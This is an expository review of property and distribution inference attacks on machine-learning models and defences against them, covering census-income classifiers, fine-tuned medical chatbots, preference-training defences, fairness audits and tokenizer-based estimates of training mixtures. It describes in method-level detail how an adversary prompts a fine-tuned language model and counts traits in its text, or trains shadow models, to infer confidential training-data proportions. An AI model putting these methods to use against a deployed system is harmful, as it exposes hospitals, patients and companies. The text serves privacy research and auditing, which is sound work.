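W = Σ_y Pr[Y = y] · | Pr[A = 1 | Y = y] under G₁(D) − Pr[A = 1 | Y = y] under G₀(D) |

W is 1 if one candidate contains only men and the other only women. It is 0.3 if women make up 50% of one candidate and 20% of the other, among both positive and negative labels.

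Each candidate in the experiments contained only one group. For the main experiment, Naidu took census records of 195,665 Californians (ACS Income) and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The table gives averages over ten runs. The accuracy gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on one group and its accuracy on the other.

| Groups | Accuracy gap | Δ_EO | Accuracy on the original group |
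|---|---|---|---|
| Men, then women | 14.3 → 2.5 points | 78.0% → 4.3% | 79.6% → 75.7% |
| White, then non-white | 15.3 → 3.7 points | 78.6% → 5.5% | 79.7% → 71.1% |

Accuracy falls much more than with re-sampling. Most of the reduction in the gap between men and women came from continued training on both groups, which lowered it to 4.2 points with λ = 0. The penalty lowered it by a further 1.7 points.

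The larger problem is that the theorem does not limit the adversary's advantage in the inference game. That advantage compares the adversary's guesses about models trained on different distributions, but the proof replaces it with the difference between one model's rates of positive predictions on the two distributions. A model can have the same rate on both and still reveal which distribution it was trained on.

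For example, suppose that every model trained on G₀(D) outputs 0.6 for every input, and every model trained on G₁(D) outputs 0.7. This would happen if the features were useless and 60% of the labels were positive under one candidate and 70% under the other, because the best model would then output the overall share of positive labels. All these models have Δ_EO = 0, so the theorem gives an advantage of zero. The Loss Test also fails, because every model predicts class 1 for every input. But a victim that outputs 0.7 has a KL divergence of 0.0226 from the G₀ shadow models and zero from the G₁ shadow models, so the KL attack is always right and has an advantage of 1. If the two outputs were 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the predicted labels alone would be enough to distinguish the candidates.

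The theorem has a gap even for one model, because the proof uses the same share of positive labels for both distributions. For example, a perfect income classifier makes no errors, so its Δ_EO is zero, but it still predicts high incomes more often for whichever group has more high earners.

Naidu acknowledges a similar problem with the accuracy gap. If Δ_EO is zero, the gap is still

Δπ · (TPR + FPR − 1)

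Here Δπ is the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels, TPR is the share of positive cases that the model labels positive, and FPR is the share of negative cases that it labels positive. A model that predicts a low income for everyone is perfectly fair by this criterion, but if 45% of men and 33% of women have high incomes, it is right for 55% of men and 67% of women. A heavy penalty can push a model toward such predictions. At λ = 5, Δ_EO fell to 1.3% but the accuracy gap rose to 10.8 points, and the bound failed in eight of ten runs. Naidu recommends keeping λ between 0.5 and 2.

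The experiments are weak evidence about stronger attacks. Naidu evaluated only the accuracy gap, which is the Loss Test's signal, and counted a gap below 10 points as undetectable. But the Loss Test uses only the sign of the gap, and with test sets of roughly 20,000 people per group, a gap of 2.5 points is far larger than sampling error. It is unknown whether that sign reveals the training distribution, because every experiment started with the same group. A model can also leak a lot when the gap is tiny. For mixtures with between 50% and 90% men, the gap was at most 1.6 points before any defence, yet the KL attack could often tell such mixtures apart on Census19.

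Naidu leaves meta-classifiers to future work but expects fairness to weaken them because it removes differences between groups. The example with outputs of 0.6 and 0.7 shows why removing those differences need not prevent distribution inference. An informed adversary would train half of the shadow models on each candidate distribution, apply fair fine-tuning to all of them, and compare their predictions with the victim's. Until someone tests this attack, fair fine-tuning is better regarded as a fairness method than as a defence against distribution inference.

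### Training a model to fool an attack

Other defences start from a particular attack and change the model until that attack fails. Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022) proposed one such defence, property unlearning, in *Lessons Learned*. The trainer first trains shadow models and a white-box meta-classifier of the kind Ganju and colleagues introduced, as an adversary would. The trainer then uses the meta-classifier's gradients to adjust the finished model's parameters until the meta-classifier can no longer identify which property the training data had.

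This defense worked well against the meta-classifier that the trainer had used, but not against such attacks in general. Stock and colleagues investigated why with LIME, a tool that estimates which inputs a classifier relies on. They found that meta-classifiers with the same goal rely on different parts of the victim model, so changing the parts that one uses can leave enough information for another. They conjecture that the property is spread throughout a network's weights and that no adjustment after training can remove it completely without ruining the model. They report that protecting against a specific attacker reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas Suri and colleagues describe large drops in task performance.

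Stock and colleagues describe their method as protection against the stronger, white-box adversary, but it does not necessarily protect against a black-box one. Changing the parameters to fool one white-box attack need not change the predictions much, and the KL attack uses only predictions. In an earlier proposal by Ganju and colleagues, the trainer multiplies the weights leading into a neuron by a positive constant and divides the weights leading out of it by the same constant. In many networks, this changes the parameters but leaves every output the same, so the result of the KL attack does not change either.

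Yang and colleagues tried to make this type of defence harder to evade. Their method, from September 2025, is meant for companies that sell access to their models, and it treats defence as an arms race. A simulated adversary fits a meta-classifier, giving more weight to the shadow models that most resemble the victim. The trainer then changes the victim to maximise

(the attack's error) − λ · (the victim's error at its own task)

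The adversary refits the meta-classifier to the changed victim model, and the two sides take turns until neither changes much. The defence works with either the victim's parameters or its outputs.

The researchers tested the defence on a Portuguese bank's marketing records, where the secret was whether more or less than 5% of customers had defaulted on a loan. With black-box access, their reweighted attack succeeded 52% of the time on defended models, which predicted customers' decisions with 89.6% accuracy. When they built the defence against ZTO instead of the reweighted attack, the success rate was 61%. They used 100 random splits of the data. If each split supplied one victim, a success rate has a standard error of about five points, so some of this difference could be chance.

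The defence also did better than its rivals against the PIN-style white-box attack and ZTO. Yang and colleagues did not test it against the KL attack, which found far more than ZTO on every data set in the earlier benchmark. Their simulated adversary adapts to the victim but keeps using undefended shadow models. A fully informed adversary would also apply the defence to the shadow models, and could then learn what defended models with high and low default rates look like. Maximising an attack's error is also risky because, if the defence made the attack wrong most of the time, an adversary who expected this could reverse the answer.

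### Causal learning

Hartmann and colleagues proposed a defence against leakage that arises when the candidate distributions differ in the expected label for given features. It aims to make the model rely only on features that cause the label, because causal relationships should be the same in every distribution. Their example is a classifier for cows and camels. If most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, an ordinary model may learn to recognise the background, while a causal model should rely on the hump.

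The defended models use invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which needs training data from several environments, such as different regions or contributors. IRM learns a representation of the features, Φ(X), for which the same predictor is optimal in every environment. If E[Y|Φ(X)] is the same in every environment, adding or removing one contributor does not change the ideal predictions, so a black-box adversary has no such change to learn from.

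The argument concerns distributional membership inference, where the adversary wants to know whether a particular person or organisation contributed data. Hartmann and colleagues tested the defence on synthetic data, using meta-classifier attacks, and found that it could help even when the adversary saw the parameters. They did not test it on real data or against the KL attack. The defence works only if training finds the causal features, and a model that ignores other useful features may predict less well on data like its training data. Errors from a wrong model or too little data can still leak information.

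The results for adversarial training are also a reason for caution. Suri and colleagues thought it had moved their smile detectors towards causal features, yet the attack became more accurate. This makes tests on real data more important, though it doesn't refute the proposal, because adversarial training is not IRM.

### Guarantees for distributions

None of the defences so far guarantees that an adversary can't tell the two candidates apart. Distribution privacy, the framework that Chen and Ohrimenko use, is designed to give this guarantee. It has the same form as differential privacy, but compares two distributions that the data might come from instead of two data sets that differ in one record. For every protected pair θ₀ and θ₁ and every set R of possible outputs, it requires

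Pr(output ∈ R | data from θ₀) ≤ e^ε · Pr(output ∈ R | data from θ₁) + δ

and the same with the distributions swapped. If θ₀ and θ₁ are the candidates in the inference game, this limits every attack, whatever method it uses. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no adversary could be right more than 52.5% of the time.

Chen and Ohrimenko achieve this for published statistics, not for trained models. Their simplest method adds noise proportional to the largest difference in the statistics' expected values between any protected pair of distributions. It assumes that changing the distribution shifts the statistics without changing the shape of their spread. If the shift is always in a known direction, adding noise in that direction alone is enough.

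One experiment tested the new defences on five statistics, including average age and the number of women, about groups of 100 people from US census data. A logistic-regression meta-classifier had to infer from these statistics whether 45% or 55% of a group earned more than $50,000. It was right 75% of the time without a defence and close to 50% of the time with the new defences at ε = 0.1.

The noise needed to stop the attack made the statistics nearly useless. Even at ε = 0.2, which requires less noise, the typical error across the five statistics was 177 for the basic method with Gaussian noise and 70 for the best variant, although none of the true values could exceed about 100. Group differential privacy was far worse, with an error of 7,395.

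Extending the guarantee to a classifier would require knowing how the whole trained model, or all of its outputs, varies under each candidate distribution. That variation is much harder to describe than the variation in five averages. In 2022, Suri and colleagues knew of no defence with a theoretical guarantee against distribution inference from trained models.

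## Studies of language models, audits and deployed systems

The KL attack compares the short lists of probabilities that classifiers return, but a language model generates text by repeatedly drawing a token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands of possibilities. The same prompt can produce a different answer each time, and many services return only the text, so an adversary can't compare two models' answers number by number. Each shadow model is also a large language model, so training it takes a lot of computation. An adversary without two candidate ratios in mind will want to estimate the ratio itself.

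### Counting a property in generated text

In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) studied models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on a company's own data. They fine-tuned models in two ways on ChatDoctor, a collection of conversations in which patients describe a problem and doctors reply. In question-answering mode, the training loss covers only the doctor's reply, so the model learns how doctors respond to a given message. In chat-completion mode, the loss covers the whole conversation, so the model also learns what patients write.

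The adversary had to estimate the share of female patients. For each mode, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-1, Pythia and Llama-3, three open models with roughly seven or eight billion parameters. Llama-1 and Pythia came out before ChatDoctor, so it can't have been in their original training data. Each model had nine victim versions, trained on 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women.

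The simplest attack that worked needs no shadow models, auxiliary data or candidate ratios. The adversary prompts the victim model with the start of a patient's message, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and the model completes it. GPT-4o then labels the writer of each text as a woman, a man or unclear. The adversary estimates the proportion of women from the texts with a clear label. The researchers used three prompts and generated 2,000 texts per prompt.

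The table gives the average error in percentage points over the three true ratios. Always answering 50% would give an error of 13.3.

| Victim | Asking the model directly | Counting in generated text | Shadow models, perplexity | Shadow models, word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, chat-completion | 16.4 | 2.6 | 18.3 | 3.3 |
| Pythia, chat-completion | no answer | 3.8 | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3, chat-completion | 12.7 | 1.1 | 14.6 | 3.9 |
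| Llama-1, question-answering | 15.3 | 17.8 | 20.7 | 8.5 |
| Pythia, question-answering | no answer | 26.8 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3, question-answering | 13.0 | 14.5 | 19.1 | 8.8 |

Counting works very well in chat-completion mode, where 500 texts were enough to bring the error for Llama-3 below two percentage points. In question-answering mode it does worse than always answering 50%, because the victim model was not trained on the patients' side of the conversation and still generates the same kind of patient as before fine-tuning. When the true share was 30%, the estimate for Llama-1 was about 66%, close to the 64% the model produced without fine-tuning. A company whose chatbot only answers questions is therefore much less exposed to this attack.

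The researchers also estimated how common three diagnoses were in the training data of models trained on 50,000 conversations. In chat-completion mode, the errors were below two percentage points for mental disorders (true share 5.1%) and digestive disorders (12.7%), but between 4.6 and 7.0 points for childbirth (10.6%). Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models less likely to write about pregnancy. They report that the attack beat its baselines throughout, but their table has exceptions. For mental disorders, Pythia's error was 1.88 points after fine-tuning and 1.84 before, so the attack revealed nothing about the training data. A small error on a rare property can mean that the estimate from the original model was already close.

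### Shadow models and word frequencies

The word-frequency attack recovers some of what counting misses in question-answering mode. It works as follows.

1. The adversary fine-tunes five or six shadow models at each of seven ratios, from 20% to 80% women.
2. Each shadow model writes about 100,000 texts per prompt, and the adversary records the share of texts that contain each word.
3. A standard selection method keeps the words whose frequencies best predict the ratio.
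4. The adversary trains XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to estimate the ratio from these frequencies.
5. The adversary measures the same frequencies in the victim's texts and applies the trained estimator.

The KL attack compares the victim with a shadow model on one probe at a time, then averages the divergences and chooses the nearer of two families. The word-frequency attack reduces each model to a list of word frequencies and learns to predict a ratio from that list, without comparing two models on the same input. This makes it closer to ZTO, the black-box attack with a meta-classifier, but it outputs a number instead of choosing between two candidates. The perplexity attack in the table is related to the older tests based on accuracy. It uses only two numbers per model, which measure how well the model predicts text from women and from men. Neither this study nor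 its sequel tested the KL attack.

In chat-completion mode, most of the selected words are obviously related to gender. For Llama-1, the share of women had a correlation of 0.96 with the frequency of "female" and −0.96 with the frequency of "his". In question-answering mode, the correlations are weaker and some of the words have no obvious link to gender, such as "regularly", "yielding" and "squats" for Llama-3. The small pool of male patients may be one reason. If the adversary's half of the data has the same mix as the whole, it holds about 5,250 conversations with men, and a shadow model with 20% women needs 5,200 of them. All shadow models with that share of women would then learn from almost the same men, and a word could be useful only because a few of those men's conversations contain it.

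The test also favours the attack because the victims' ratios of 30%, 50% and 70% are all among the seven ratios used for the shadow models, and decision trees tend to return values they have seen in training. For Llama-1 in chat-completion mode, the error at 50% was exactly zero for all three victims. A harder test would use a victim trained on data with a ratio not used for the shadow models, such as 45% women.

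In question-answering mode, the adversary must also know which model the victim started from. When the researchers attacked Llama-1 with shadow models based on Llama-3, the error in this mode at true ratios of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 percentage points to about 20, no better than always answering 50%. The mismatch made little difference in chat-completion mode.

The attack takes much more computation on language models than on the small classifiers in earlier experiments. Fine-tuning one shadow model took 1.5 to 3 hours on two graphics processors, and generating 100,000 texts took 2 to 5 hours on one. For 35 shadow models and three prompts, the total is between 315 and 735 processor-hours, mostly for generating text. A company could afford this, but the victim model must also generate about 300,000 texts, which a commercial provider might notice or charge for. By comparison, the KL attack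 needs around 1,000 queries.

### Preference training as a defence

*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, published by the same four researchers in June 2026, proposes a defence based on preference training. This method rewards some outputs over others, and developers use it to make chatbots more helpful or less toxic. Here the trainer uses it after fine-tuning to push the share of women in the model's texts towards a chosen target, such as 50%, without the original training data.

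The paper adapts two standard methods. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the trainer has the model write several texts and labels them. If women are under-represented, the trainer pairs texts about women with texts about men and trains the model with the texts about women as the preferred ones. If women are over-represented, the texts about men are preferred. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a new batch of texts at every step. If the current share r̂ is below the target r_t by more than a tolerance ε, texts with the property get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If r̂ is above r_t + ε, the trainer swaps the rewards. Training stops once the share is within ε of the target.

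The researchers tested the defence on Llama-1 with ChatDoctor, at the same three ratios and with a target of 50%. The table gives the attacks' average errors in percentage points, so higher values mean better protection.

| ChatDoctor | Counting, chat-completion | Word frequency, chat-completion | Counting, question-answering | Word frequency, question-answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.5 | 3.3 | 18.1 | 10.0 |
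| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 14.8 | 13.9 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 28.8 |
| Always answering 50% | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Both methods stopped the counting attack in chat-completion mode. They were less effective against the word-frequency attack, which the trainer doesn't optimise against. That attack's error roughly doubled but remained well below that of a blind guess.

The second data set was MedCalc-Bench, a collection of medical calculation problems, with Qwen-2.5-7B as the model. The secret was the share of problems that mention a certain formula for kidney function, which was 3%, 5% or 7%. In chat-completion mode, the word-frequency attack's error rose from 0.9 percentage points to 1.4 with DPO and 1.3 with GRPO, about the same as always answering 5%. But even without a defence, the attack was only slightly better than that guess, so the defence had little advantage to remove.

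The defended models remained useful on MedCalc-Bench, where both they and the undefended model solved about 37% of the problems in chat-completion mode, up from 17% before fine-tuning. Re-sampling the training data lowered this to 35%. On ChatDoctor, the defended models' utility score hardly changed, but the original model scored slightly higher than all of them without any fine-tuning, so the score can't be used to tell whether the defence damaged what the models learned from fine-tuning.

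An adversary who expects the defence could probably do better. The shadow models in these tests were undefended, but the adversary could apply the same preference training to them and look for words that still track the ratio. One such word is "her". On prompts not used to train the defence, its frequency still had a correlation of 0.92 with the true share of women after GRPO and 0.90 after DPO. The defence also protected less well against simple counting on these prompts, where the counting estimate was off by 11.7 points with DPO and 7.6 with GRPO.

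DPO may itself leak information about the true ratio. The defended models' output was on average 4.3 points from the target and 17.4 points from the true ratio. If they had all hit the target exactly, the second figure would be 13.3. The excess suggests that DPO tends to overshoot, so that a model trained on 30% women writes slightly more than 50%. In that case, an adversary who knew about the defence could infer from an output slightly above 50% that the training data contained less than 50% women.

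*QuanText* (September 2026) protects text that an organisation publishes, not a trained model. It picks a new distribution of attributes at random from those closest to the real one, then has a language model rewrite each text so that the collection matches the new distribution. For a single attribute, if the rewriting is perfect and style reveals nothing about content, the best attacker's chance of guessing the real distribution grows by at most a factor of γ/k, where γ is the number of possible distributions and k is how many of the closest ones the method chooses from. In one test on political tweets, lowering this factor from 12 to 2 raised the error of a counting attack from about 1 point to 10 and reduced overall text quality from 0.85 to 0.77. The researchers did not test the method against shadow models trained on the rewritten text.

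### The same inference in an auditor's hands

*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* acknowledges that a company could use the paper's defence to hide demographic bias in training data. Outsiders looking for such bias face the same problem as an adversary, because the company is unlikely to show them the data.

Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022) designed a test for this purpose in *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*. The auditor knows the distribution that the company should have used, such as equal numbers of men and women, but has no second candidate distribution to compare it with. The auditor also knows the learning algorithm and the size of the training set, perhaps from company documents.

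1. The auditor trains two models on balanced data. One plays the part of the company's model, and the other is the shadow model.
2. The auditor trains a logistic regression to tell the two apart by their average accuracy on batches of queries.
3. The auditor measures how much better the regression does this on one group than on the other.
4. Repeating these steps with new samples shows how large this gap can be by chance.
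5. The auditor then puts the company's model in the place of the first model. If the gap is larger than 90% of the chance gaps, the auditor concludes that a group was under-represented.

The test relies on overfitting, which makes a model more accurate on inputs that resemble its training records. If a company trained its model only on men, the model should differ from a balanced shadow model in one direction on men and in the opposite direction on women. The auditor compares the groups because the two differences can cancel out when averaged over everyone.

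Juarez and colleagues applied the test to models that predict income from Californian census records, with women under-represented, and to models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with Asian patients under-represented relative to white patients. The test is set to wrongly flag 10% of models trained on balanced data.

| Share of the larger group in training | Income models flagged | Warfarin models flagged |
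|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% |
| 80% | 41% | 38% |
| 70% | 24% | 24% |
| 60% | 15% | 12% |

The audit reliably detects a group that is absent or nearly absent, but it misses most cases where the group makes up 20% of the data. An auditor who has data labelled by group could also train shadow models at several ratios and run the KL attack, which often distinguished smaller shifts on other census data. Nobody appears to have tried this in an audit.

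A simpler audit flags any model that is clearly less accurate for one group. This fails on the income data, because the models predicted women's incomes more accurately than men's (80.3% against 77.5%) even when 80% of the training records came from men. On UTKFace photographs, where the models were less accurate for the under-represented group, the simpler audit flagged 99% of models trained only on white faces, compared with 64% for the new test.

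The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common the problem is. Suppose that one company in ten trains on 80% men and the others use balanced data. Out of 1,000 audited models, the test would correctly flag 41 and wrongly flag 90, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct. The auditor could choose a stricter threshold, but would then miss more of the real cases.

Knowing the make-up of the training data doesn't settle whether a model is fair. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the same data can produce models that behave very differently, depending on the architecture and training. The inference is useful because it suggests a cause for an accuracy gap between groups. A company can dismiss such a gap by saying that one group is harder to predict, but if that group was missing from the training data, the company can collect more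 data on it.

### Evidence from deployed systems

No published study appears to have used the KL attack, or any other shadow-model attack, against a deployed commercial system. In the closest demonstration, *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Hayase, Liu and colleagues studied tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens before a language model reads it. Their method uses neither shadow models nor queries. Developers publish tokenizers even for closed models because customers pay by the token and, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, want to check the count.

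The usual type of tokenizer starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in its training text. The published list of merges therefore records which pair was the most frequent at each step. Suppose for illustration that "th" occurs 30 times per thousand characters in English and 5 times in program code, while a semicolon followed by a new line occurs once in English and 20 times in code. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair before "th", the share of code, a, must satisfy

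20a + 1·(1 − a) ≥ 5a + 30·(1 − a)

so a is at least 66%. The attack collects such inequalities for thousands of merges and finds the mixture that violates them least.

The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for tokenizers that the researchers trained on five languages, and about 1.3 points for those trained on five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages. When the researchers used Wikipedia instead of web pages as their sample of each of ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7. This is one of the few measurements of how much accuracy an adversary loses by using unrepresentative data, though it comes from a very different attack.

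The method estimated that non-English text made up 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer, and that code made up 63% for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 57.5% for the one used by early versions of Claude. A tokenizer's training data may differ from the model's. For the first LLaMA model, the method estimated that books made up 23% of the tokenizer's training data, while Meta had reported 4.5% for the model's. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture.

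Other researchers have estimated the training mixture from what a model writes. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) let models write from an empty prompt and found a correlation of 0.92 between the share of web text in the output and in the training data. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) added a correction for the mistakes of the classifier that sorts the texts. It measures how often the classifier confuses one category with another on texts of known origin, then solves for the mixture that would produce the observed labels. On open models with published recipes, the estimated and true mixtures overlapped by 79% to 95% for six broad categories, 62% to 66% for 17 categories, and only 30% for 87 programming languages. The method needs no shadow models and could be used on any model that returns text, but these results come from open models because checking the estimates requires knowing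 the true mixture.

### How serious is the risk?

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* argues that property inference poses little risk to personal privacy. It objects that European rules treat publishing a model as if it were as risky as publishing the data, and warns that differential privacy can lower accuracy by ten points or more. If the risk is small, developers lose that accuracy for nothing. They gain no protection against distribution inference in any case, because differential privacy isn't designed to hide ratios in the training data.

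The paper's exception for a single phone's data in federated learning also applies to any small or uniform group. If an attack shows that every patient in a training set has a certain disease, anyone known to be in the set has it. Ratios of 0% and 100% are the easiest to detect, so attacks work best where they reveal the most about individuals. The paper's conclusion holds for a large and mixed data set.

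But people can be harmed without being identified. Huang and colleagues give the example of a hospital that treats many patients with HIV and keeps this quiet to avoid stigma. Naidu suggests that an insurer could use what it learns about a hospital's patients to discriminate against them when setting terms. In both cases, the adversary can harm everyone associated with the hospital without knowing any patient's diagnosis.

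The case for business confidentiality is simpler. A customer-service model might reveal that a company mainly serves people on low incomes, which is irrelevant to answering their questions but could be useful to a competitor. However, a competitor might not bother with an attack using shadow models. It would need similar customer data and knowledge of how the company trained its model, and a firm with that much information may be able to estimate its rival's customer base through ordinary market research. Generating text from the model and counting how often a customer trait appears avoids most of these requirements, so the most plausible target is a model that has learned to write customers' messages.
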